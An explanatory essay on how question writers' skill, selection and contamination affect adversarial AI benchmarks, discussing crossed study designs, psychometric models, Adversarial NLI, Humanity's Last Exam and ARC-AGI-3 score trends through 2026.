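The human figure may also be too low. A team's first answer earned no points, and the players knew they would get help. In about half the cases, they had no answer or were not confident in the one they had. Players competing without AI would have had more reason to work out an answer.

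Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their questions create "systematic skill gaps", and that AI failures may be less predictable elsewhere. This matters for their finding that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting an AI teammate, which stopped it from answering. Teams could do this before each of the tournament's buzzer questions, and they muted their teammates up to 30% more often on topics where AI struggled, such as music. A themed round makes that decision easier, because a team that sees the AI fail on the first few questions can expect it to fail on the next ones. The study has no set of ordinary questions by the same writers, so it can't show how much of the benefit would remain without the themes and the deliberate gaps.

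## Study designs that separate the writer from the model

Researchers can correct faulty questions or recruit new human answerers after finishing a test. The writers' influence is harder to measure afterward, because measuring it depends on who wrote questions against which model. The most informative design is a crossed one, in which every writer writes questions against every model.

### Two effects in one equation

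The novice and the expert in the earlier worked example form the smallest possible crossed design. The novice fooled the older model with 20% of questions and the better model with 10%, while the expert fooled them with 60% and 40%. The pattern is clearer in odds, the number of failures per correct answer. A fooling rate of 60% gives odds of 60/40, or 1.5.

| | Novice | Expert | Expert's odds ÷ novice's |
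|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.25 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Better model | 0.11 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Older model's odds ÷ better model's | 2.25 | 2.25 | |

The expert multiplies the odds of failure by 6 against either model, and the better model divides them by 2.25 for either writer. Logarithms turn this into a subtraction:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w − m

Here p is the chance that the model fails, w is the writer effect, and m is the model effect, meaning how well the model resists being fooled. Only the difference between w and m matters, so we can set the novice's w to 0. The older model then has m = 1.39, the better model has m = 2.20, and the expert has w = 1.79. For the expert against the better model, w − m is −0.41, which gives a fooling rate of 40%.

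The expert's advantage looks larger against the older model (40 percentage points) than against the better one (30 points), but it is the same when measured in odds. The advantages are equal in odds only because the example's numbers fit the equation exactly, and real numbers may not.

### Ancestors in educational testing

Psychometricians have used equations like this for decades. In the two-parameter model with γ = 1, the log-odds of a wrong answer are the question's difficulty minus the answerer's ability, so w corresponds to difficulty and m to ability. The linear logistic test model explains difficulty as a sum of effects from a question's features, such as the number of reasoning steps, and the writer can be one of those features.

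Many-facet Rasch measurement adds terms for other influences on a score, such as the strictness of the examiner who marks an essay. *Using Rasch analysis to examine raters' expertise Turkish teacher candidates' competency levels* (Sayin and Sata, 2022) applied it to test questions written by 84 trainee teachers and examined how the raters' expertise affected the scores. *Application*, a textbook chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab, uses a similar equation for attacks on AI systems, with a term for the strength of each attack but none for the attacker.

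Generalizability theory splits the variance in scores by source. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* describes it as a way to "disentangle multiple sources of error" in a measurement. In the worked example, the writer accounts for 83% of the variance in the log-odds and the model for 17%.

Such figures help researchers decide how many writers they need. Suppose writer effects have a standard deviation of 0.9, about the same as in the example. If a different writer attacks each model, the difference between the two writers has a standard deviation of 1.27, larger than the 0.81 that separates the models. With ten different writers for each model, the standard deviation of the difference between the two groups' averages is 0.40. If the same writers attack both models, their general skill cancels out, however much they differ.

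### One writing team per test

Suppose researchers publish only the novice's result against the older model (20%) and the expert's result against the better one (40%). The odds of failure have risen from 0.25 to 0.67, or by a factor of 2.67. Many combinations of writer and model would produce the same rise:

| Second writer's effect on the odds | Second model's effect on the odds | Combined effect |
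|---|---|---|
| None | Multiplies by 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Multiplies by 2.67 | None | 2.67 |
| Multiplies by 6 | Divides by 2.25 | 2.67 |
| Multiplies by 26.7 | Divides by 10 | 2.67 |

The second model is easier to fool in the first row and far harder to fool in the last. Collecting more questions from the same two teams would make the 2.67 more precise but could not show which row is correct.

A third result would give an answer if the effects combine by multiplication. From 20%, 60% and 10%, the equation predicts 40% for the remaining pair. A study needs all four results because only the fourth can test that prediction.

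Each writer has to write new questions against each model, with the same tools and the same number of tries. Running the better model on questions written against the older one shows only how well those questions transfer, because nobody has searched for the better model's own weaknesses. Writers improve with practice, so half should start with the older model and half with the better one.

### Knowledge of one particular model

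A writer may be especially good against one model. An interaction term, k, represents this:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w − m + k

Suppose the expert practices on the older model for a month and their fooling rate against it rises from 60% to 80%, while the other three rates stay the same. The expert's odds of fooling the older model are now 16 times the novice's, but their odds of fooling the better model are still 6 times the novice's. The ratio of these two odds ratios, about 2.7, is the interaction.

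With only two writers and two models, the cause would remain uncertain, because the novice might have some special knowledge of the better model. Researchers could settle this by recruiting many writers and randomly assigning each one a model to practice on.

Detecting an interaction also takes a lot of data. With 100 questions for each pair of writer and model, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.7 would run from about 0.95 to 7.5, so the ratio could be due to chance. With 400 questions for each pair, the interval would run from 1.6 to 4.5.

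The study of AI referees in a role-playing game used a crossed design with AI models as the writers, which allowed it to show that the apparent family effects came from differences in the writers' general strength. The same design costs much more with human writers.

### Writing with and without a model

Random assignment is a cheaper way to stop differences between writers from distorting a comparison. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, used it in a study with 984 crowd workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. They randomly assigned each writer to fool the language model BERT, to fool another language model, ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. Writers earned 75 cents per passage, plus 15 cents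 for each question that fooled a model.

Each group produced about 50,000 questions. For every passage where at least one question had fooled the target model, the researchers counted the questions that had fooled it. They then built three sets with that number of questions per passage: the successful questions, a random draw from all the adversarial attempts, and a random draw from the ordinary questions. Comparing the two random draws shows roughly how much harder questions become when writers try to fool a model. Comparing the random draw of attempts with the successful questions shows the effect of keeping only questions that fooled the model.

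The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. None of the models had trained on the new questions.

| Target | Answering model | Ordinary questions | All adversarial attempts | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | 32.5 | 29.6 | 0 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 32.7 | 28.6 | 7.3 |
| ELECTRA | ELECTRA | 44.8 | 40.2 | 0 |
| ELECTRA | BERT | 63.8 | 56.7 | 23.3 |
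| ELECTRA | RoBERTa | 64.5 | 59.1 | 49.2 |

(The published scores for ELECTRA on questions aimed at BERT repeat BERT's own almost exactly, which looks like a copying error, so the table omits them.)

Trying to fool a model lowered scores by only 3 to 7 points. Keeping only the questions that succeeded lowered them by another 10 to 40. Even the 3-to-7-point drop may be an overestimate, because a passage entered the comparison only if an adversarial question about it had succeeded. That favors passages where the adversarial writers got lucky, with no similar selection for the ordinary questions.

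Comparisons between the two targets are less reliable. BERT scored 32.5% on the ordinary questions in one comparison and 63.8% in the other, a surprisingly large difference given that the same group of workers wrote both sets using passages from a single pool.

Writers asked fewer "when" questions when they were trying to fool BERT. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample of attempts to fool BERT and 50 among the successful attempts. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and that the writers noticed. About half of the drop from 148 to 50 came from the writers' choices and about half from selecting only the successful questions.

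Because the two adversarial groups were comparable, their fooling rates also provide a comparison of the models. The final sets contain about 13,600 questions that fooled BERT and 17,500 that fooled ELECTRA. If these sets include every question that fooled a model, writers fooled BERT about 27% of the time and ELECTRA about 35%. Yet ELECTRA had scored slightly higher on ordinary test questions (74.2% to 73.1%), so two models with similar ordinary scores can differ in how easily writers fool them.

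Random assignment makes the groups similar in average skill, but it doesn't measure how much individual writers differ. Each worker attacked at most one model, so the design can't show whether a particular writer was unusually good against it. The workers also wrote quickly, taking two to three minutes for five questions in pilot studies. Experts who spent longer might have had a much larger effect. The study also has no human scores on the three sets, so it can't show how adversarial writing changes the gap between people and models.

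### Human and machine scores under both conditions

Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) measured that gap in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* They screened 1,050 crowd workers and accepted 72 as writers, of whom 49 took part. They randomly assigned each writer to write ordinary or adversarial multiple-choice questions about passages from seven sources, including children's stories, law school exams and Wikipedia. Adversarial writers earned an extra dollar for fooling the target model, UnifiedQA, but could submit a question anyway after three failed attempts.

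The finished collection had 4,340 questions, half of each kind. Five other people answered each question. The researchers used two of the answers to check whether the question was valid and took the majority answer of the other three as the human response. They also tested eight models that the writers had not targeted.

| | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | Increase in the odds of a wrong answer |
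|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0% | 85.7% | × 1.35 |
| Average of eight other models | 81.6% | 67.4% | × 2.1 |
| Target model | 72.4% | 27.1% | × 7.1 |

The gap between people and the eight models grew from 7.5 points to 18.3, although neither the people nor the models had changed in ability. The gap between people and the target model alone was 16.6 points on the ordinary questions and 58.6 on the adversarial ones.

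The last column can be split in the same way as the odds in the worked example. The adversarial questions were somewhat harder for everyone, which multiplied the odds of error by 1.35. The odds rose by a further factor of about 1.6 for AI models in general, and by another factor of 3.3 for the target. The factor of 3.3 includes accidental failures that would disappear on a rerun.

This split is approximate. The eight models came from only two families, and four were copies of RoBERTa trained from different random starts. The validity check removed the 8% of ordinary questions and 11% of adversarial ones that both checkers got wrong. Some of those may have been valid but hard, so the factor of 1.35 for people could be too low.

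The human scores also come from majority votes among three people. If their errors were independent and every question equally hard, a majority score of 89% would correspond to about 79% for one person, slightly below the average model's score. Real errors overlap, so one person's true score is probably between 79% and 89%.

Sugawara and colleagues give no results for individual writers. Each writer could contribute up to 250 questions, so as few as nine people could have written all 2,170 questions of one kind. With so few writers, random assignment may have left one group more skilled than the other. The groups could also have become less alike because 23 writers qualified but did not take part.

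The adversarial writers concentrated on fewer kinds of question. In a sample that the researchers labeled by hand, 11.6% of the adversarial questions required numerical reasoning, compared with 3.7% of the ordinary ones. Only 17% of the adversarial questions asked about causes, processes or motives, compared with 40% of the ordinary ones. Part of the wider gap may therefore reflect a different mixture of skills that the questions required.

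### Comparing models at equal difficulty

Researchers can sometimes correct an adversarial test after building it. A 2023 method by Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, groups questions by difficulty and calculates a model's accuracy in each group. It then weights those accuracies by how common each difficulty was in the original pool:

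Original score = Σ (share of the original pool at difficulty h × accuracy at difficulty h)

Suppose the original pool is 80% easy and 20% hard, and the adversarial version is 40% easy and 60% hard. A model that gets 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right scores 66% on the adversarial version. Restoring the original proportions gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82%.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried this correction on three collections of small images. They measured an image's difficulty by how often earlier AI systems had misclassified it, then made adversarial collections that included more hard images from the same pool. On CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten categories, one neural network scored 69.1% on the adversarial test. The correction predicted that it would score 76.4% on the original images, and it actually scored 76.7%.

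The method worked less well when the researchers also balanced the number of hard images in each category, which changed the kind of image at each level of difficulty. In that case, it predicted a score of 78.8% for a simpler network on a set of clothing pictures, but the actual score was 75.0%.

The method requires the hard questions to be typical of the hard questions in the original pool. Adversarial filtering can meet this requirement if it removes easy questions at random, but filters that target one model's failures usually don't. Human writers create new questions rather than filtering a pool. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues call the original score "not recoverable" if nobody knows how the construction process changed the questions at each difficulty level.

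Comparisons with people would need another correction, because this measure of difficulty comes entirely from AI systems.

### Writer effects in human exams

Writers also affect the difficulty of ordinary exams. *Research on the Technology of Item Writing* (Roid and Haladyna, 1979) describes experiments for the US military's research agency. In one, six writers produced tests on the same material from a children's wildlife magazine, and 364 elementary school students took them. When the writers could choose their own wording, the difficulty of the questions differed greatly between writers.

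In another experiment, with four writers and 423 students, strict rules for turning sentences into questions reduced these differences between writers. But when the writers also followed mechanical rules for choosing the wrong options, the questions tended to be too easy. Roid and Haladyna concluded that test makers can control writer differences only with very detailed rules or by testing questions on students and revising them. Haladyna (1990), in *Advances in Item Design*, adds that such rules are laborious, and that researchers pay more attention to analyzing answers than to how they obtain those answers.

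The recent paper *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found that AI-written exam questions were easier for human test takers than human-written ones. The effect size was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large by the usual conventions. The two kinds of question did not differ significantly in discrimination.

Training question writers can also change the results. *Faculty development programs improve the quality of Multiple Choice Questions items' writing* reports better difficulty and discrimination figures in three medical courses after teachers attended a workshop. But it compares exams from successive academic years, so the students may have differed too. A comparison of two models has the same weakness if a different team writes the questions for each.

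*An Analysis of Test Writers' Expertise* (Enright and Bejar, 1989) found that expert writers of analogy questions were "quite good" at predicting how hard examinees would find the questions. The three writers in the 2022 adversarial contest were much less successful at predicting which questions would fool their target. Exam writers may have years of experience with similar students, while adversarial writers have to learn about each new model.

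Exam boards can often correct for an unusually hard set of questions by measuring difficulty on a trial group. That would not correct for a writer who made the questions harder only for models.

### What a test should record

Test makers should label each question with a code for its writer. They could then estimate how much writers differ and check whether a few prolific writers determine the result. Recording each writer's experience, tools and working time would help explain the differences. Yüksel (2022, *Madde Yazarı Özelliklerinin Madde Psikometrik Özelliklerine Etkisi*) measured seven characteristics of question writers in a study of 320 teachers, including subject knowledge, writing skill and knowledge of the people who would answer. A similar questionnaire for adversarial writers could ask about their experience with AI models.

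The record should include every attempt, even failed ones, and count each revision, because two fooling rates are comparable only if the writers had the same number of tries. If each draft has a 20% chance of fooling a model, a writer who can try three independent drafts has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a more extreme example, in which an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

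Developers can update a model without changing its public name, so test makers also need to record its exact version and settings and the dates of the attacks. Saving the model's answers would let other researchers check the scoring. If the model remains available, new writers can attack it later and link their results to the original writers'.

Finally, each writer should contribute anchor questions on the same subjects as their adversarial ones. Suppose people score 90% and a model scores 85% on a writer's anchors, but 88% and 60% on the same writer's adversarial questions. The gap grows from 5 points to 28, and differences between writers can't explain the increase because the same person wrote both sets. Writers should finish their anchors before they see the target model, since a writer who has learned its weaknesses may exploit them without meaning to.

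## How adversarial questions lose or keep their difficulty

Researchers often keep using an adversarial test for years after its target model is out of date, and scores on it usually rise. Part of this rise can happen without any model getting better, so reporting all of it as progress can be misleading.

### Four reasons why scores rise

Newer models may score higher than the model the questions were written to defeat because they are more capable overall. Their developers may also have fixed one weakness that the writers exploited, such as bad arithmetic, and left the models' other abilities much as they were. The questions may have entered the training data, so that the models remember the answers. Or the newer models may never have shared the target model's accidental failures, in which case they would have scored well when the test came out.

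To tell these apart, test makers have to keep some adversarial questions unpublished, along with anchor questions on the same subjects. They also need scores from other models of the same generation as the target model.

| Why the score rose | Published adversarial questions | Unpublished adversarial questions | Unpublished anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | Up | Up | Up |
| One weakness repaired | Up | Up, but only on questions that exploit it | About the same |
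| Questions in the training data | Up | About the same | About the same |
| Target's failures not shared | Up for any other model, old or new | Up in the same way | About the same |

Suppose a target model scores 0% on a set of questions chosen because it failed them, and an equally able rival of the same age scores 50%. Two years later, a new model scores 80% on the published half of the set and 65% on the unpublished half. The 15-point gap between the halves comes from training on the questions. Of the 65 points on the unpublished half, 50 reflect only the choice of target, since the old rival also scored 50%. Scores on the anchors can show where the other 15 came from. If the old models scored 50% on the anchors, a score of 65% from the new model means it is more able, while a score of 50% means somebody has repaired a particular weakness.

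Keeping questions unpublished doesn't prevent every kind of preparation. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that avoid language and specialist knowledge. In its first two versions, the test taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, explains how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The model would then have practiced on puzzles much like the private ones, even though none had leaked.

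The Foundation believes that this has happened, deliberately or not. Its prompt to Google's Gemini 3 gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither the test nor any colors. Gemini nevertheless wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches the test's color code. One remedy is to make the unpublished puzzles different in kind from the published ones. But the two sets may then also differ in difficulty, so a gap between scores on them would no longer be clear evidence of training on the test.

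### New questions for every new model

Dynamic tests, such as Dynabench, have people write new questions against each new model. The model can't have memorized these questions because they were written after it was trained, and the writers can look for whatever weaknesses remain. *Adversarial NLI* ran three such rounds with crowd workers, who kept trying to fool the model about a given passage until they succeeded or ran out of tries.

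| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | BERT | Several copies of RoBERTa | Several copies of RoBERTa with more training data |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Tries allowed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed model errors, as a share of all examples | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Same, Wikipedia passages only | 18.3% | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

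The paper treats a lower error rate as the sign of a better model, "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". The Wikipedia row allows a partial check of the assumption about context difficulty. The overall error rate rose slightly in the third round but continued to fall on Wikipedia passages, so the new kinds of passage probably caused the rise.

There is no similar check on the writers. Between the first two rounds, the odds of a model error fell by a factor of 2.6. If practice had doubled the writers' odds of success, the second target model would be about five times as hard to fool as the first, but if the second round's writers had been half as effective, it would be only 1.3 times as hard. Pay also rose from round to round, which may have changed who took part and how hard they tried.

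Even the limit on tries affects the error rate, meaning the share of tries that fool the model. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of fooling the model on half of the passages and a 5% chance on the other half. With the same writers and model, the error rate is 18.5% if writers give up on a passage after five tries but 14.0% if they give up after ten, because nearly all the extra tries go to the hard passages.

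### Why the rounds are not on one scale

*Adversarial NLI* also tested models on the questions from all three rounds. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would give 33%.

| Answering model and training data | Ordinary questions (SNLI) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data (Round 1 target) | 91.3 | 0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 92.6 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
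| RoBERTa, plus fact-checking data | 92.7 | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa, plus Round 1 (Round 2 target) | 92.8 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, plus Round 2 (Round 3 target) | 92.9 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| XLNet, all of the above plus Round 3 | 91.8 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data, raises the Round 1 score from 0% to 47.6%. On ordinary questions the gain is 1.3 points, and on Round 2 RoBERTa does worse than BERT. Greater ability can't explain much of a jump that appears only on the questions chosen for BERT's failures. (Both models score above 90% on SNLI, which leaves little room for improvement. On a second ordinary test, RoBERTa gained about four points.)

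Training RoBERTa on Round 1 questions looks more like repairing a weakness. It raises the model's score on Round 1's separate test questions by nearly 15 points but hardly changes its scores on ordinary questions or on Round 3.

Such training partly teaches models the habits of particular writers. The researchers reserved some writers' questions for the test, so that no model trained on their work. Before training on any of the three rounds, RoBERTa scored about the same on these writers' questions (33.7%) as on the whole test (32.8%). After training on all three, it scored 49.7% on these writers' questions and 53.7% on the whole test. An adversarial test can therefore become easier because models have learned its writers' habits.

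The targets' scores on their own rounds, 0%, 19.3% and 20.4%, are not clear evidence of progress. In the later rounds, each draft question faced a copy of the model picked at random from several, so no single copy had failed every question. A fixed model's scores can't be used to convert between rounds either, because the result depends on the model. Round 3 is 19 points harder than Round 1 by XLNet's scores, but 29 points easier by BERT's. To link the rounds, the researchers would have needed to include the same anchor questions in each one or have some later writers attack the earlier target.

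### AdvScore from 2020 to 2024

Scoring the same questions over time avoids the problem of changing writers. Sung and colleagues calculated AdvScore for four question sets over five years, adding new models each year. TrickMe began as the most adversarial set but fell steeply, to 0.13. AdvQA fell least and finished highest, at 0.31. Since TrickMe had started above AdvQA, it must have lost more than half its score. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, the year Bamboogle came out.

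The changing pool of models makes the size of these falls uncertain. The only model from 2020 was DPR, the search system that missed nearly every question in the 2023 writing competition. AdvScore defines skilled models as those above their group's average, so a group of one has no skilled models. GPT-3 joined in 2021, GPT-3.5 in 2022, and GPT-4 and three smaller models in 2023. The early part of the trend therefore largely reflects the change from a search system to large language models.

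AdvQA's small decline is also less impressive than it looks. Its writers didn't start until 2023, so its scores for the first three years come from giving new questions to old models. TrickMe had been public since 2019, which gave developers longer to train on it.

Sung and colleagues suggest that Bamboogle declined because its questions are simple and all rely on combining two facts. If so, models only had to fix one weakness. They suggest that FM2 declined because models either got better at fact-checking or had similar questions in their training data. The scores can't show which explanation is right without anchors or unpublished questions. The trend also ends with models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

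### Humanity's Last Exam since its release

The selection rule for Humanity's Last Exam guaranteed low scores at first. Phan and colleagues reported 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for o1 and 13.4% for o3-mini on the questions without images. They attributed the scores above zero to noise and warned that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. They also thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025.

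That turned out to be slightly early. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40% on the uncorrected text-only questions in the tests by Zhai and colleagues. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to Anthropic's model card. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5% on 2,158 text-only questions, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. These figures come from different subsets and graders, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

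Failures that newer models didn't share can't explain most of the rise in scores. If they did, new models would have scored much higher at release, but o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 scored only 13.4% and 8.5%. Developers also couldn't have gained 40 points by fixing one weakness in their models, because the test covers more than a hundred subjects.

Memorization is harder to rule out because the questions and answers are public. For the test with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up. That prevents cheating during the test but doesn't remove anything the model learned in training. Phan and colleagues kept some questions private to check for memorization, and a much lower score on those than on the public questions would suggest it.

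Models became more capable over the same period. On the hardest problems in the mathematics test FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same two models scored 30% and 55.5%. An improvement as large as the one on FrontierMath could account for much of that rise, though the comparison is imperfect because mathematics is only part of the exam.

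### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 lost its difficulty much faster. It consists of small turn-based games, called environments, in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score for a finished level is the human baseline's action count divided by the player's, squared, so a model that needs three times as many actions as the baseline gets only 11%.

The designers used what they knew of models' weaknesses but did not select environments that a particular model had failed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says of earlier ARC-AGI tasks that "they remain hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans", and the designers had the same aim for the third version. The Foundation had concluded from the first two versions that models reason best in areas their training covers well and where answers can be checked automatically. It therefore removed the instructions, avoided similarities to existing games, and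 made the private environments different from the public ones.

A month-long preview in 2025 also showed the designers how AI systems would play the games. The winning system scored 12.58% by searching widely through possible actions until something worked. The finished test penalizes wasted actions, and the designers required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though introductory levels could be easier.

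Ten members of the public tried each environment, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. An environment that one person in five can finish would qualify 62% of the time. "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person would not solve them all. The baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it.

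When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score reached 7.8% in July. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Best score in any set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
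| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The best scores for November come from ARC Prize. Mowshowitz gives the 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and the 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

The set-up, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the test. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that these changes made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. They raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. None of the four reasons explains this gain, because the model and the questions stayed the same.

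OpenAI announced the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% result, The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. ARC Prize declined to make that claim. But the adapted set-up is arguably closer to the conditions people play under, since they remember what they were thinking one move ago. With that set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

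In the standard set-up alone, the best score still rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months. Accidental failures can't explain the rise, since the designers had not selected for them and models from four developers all scored 0.5% or less at launch. Direct leaks are also unlikely, because the official scores come from unpublished environments. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best specially built system reached 72.56% in the separate ARC Prize competition, which uses a more tightly guarded set.

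The remaining explanations are greater ability, a repaired weakness, or practice on similar games. Developers had known the format since the preview and could read published accounts of how models failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one, based on 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing public and private scores wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the designers made the public environments easier.

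ARC-AGI-3 is still hard for smaller models. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% and 2.8%.

### Which questions last longest

ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for the most years. Most AI systems scored below 20% on it from 2019 until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 comes from the same organization and follows the same principle, but a model nearly reached 100% within six months. The designers probably hadn't become less skilled, since models were improving much faster in 2026. How long a test lasts therefore depends heavily on when it came out.

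Tests from the same period are easier to compare. ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam both appeared in early 2025. By November 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 95.8%, while the best on Humanity's Last Exam had been about 55% in August. The kind of skill each test measures probably explains much of the gap. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles share one format, and a computer can check the solutions, so developers can generate as much practice material as they want. On Humanity's Last Exam, learning an obscure fact about hummingbird anatomy doesn't help a model translate an ancient inscription. Some of the exam's lasting difficulty is spurious, however, because some of its reference answers are wrong and even a better model would lose points on those questions.

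Variety may also explain why AdvQA stayed difficult for longer than Bamboogle. AdvQA's writers used many techniques, so developers couldn't make the whole set easy by teaching models to combine two facts. The difference partly reflects the writers' skill, but different people answered the two sets, which also affects their AdvScores.

The strength of the target model also seems to matter. XLNet was never a target in *Adversarial NLI*. After training on all three rounds, it scored 67.6% on the questions written against BERT but 48.3% on those written against the strongest version of RoBERTa. Crowd workers wrote both sets. As in *Beat the AI*, a stronger target seems to have led writers to produce questions that were harder for other models too. But the later writers also had more tries, higher pay, perhaps more practice, and a wider range of passages.

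Researchers could separate the effect of the writers' skill from that of the skill being tested by having the same people write questions on several subjects to fool the same target, then testing each new generation of models on those questions. If one writer's questions stayed hard across all the subjects, the writer's skill would explain it. If everyone's questions on one subject stayed hard, the subject would be the better explanation.
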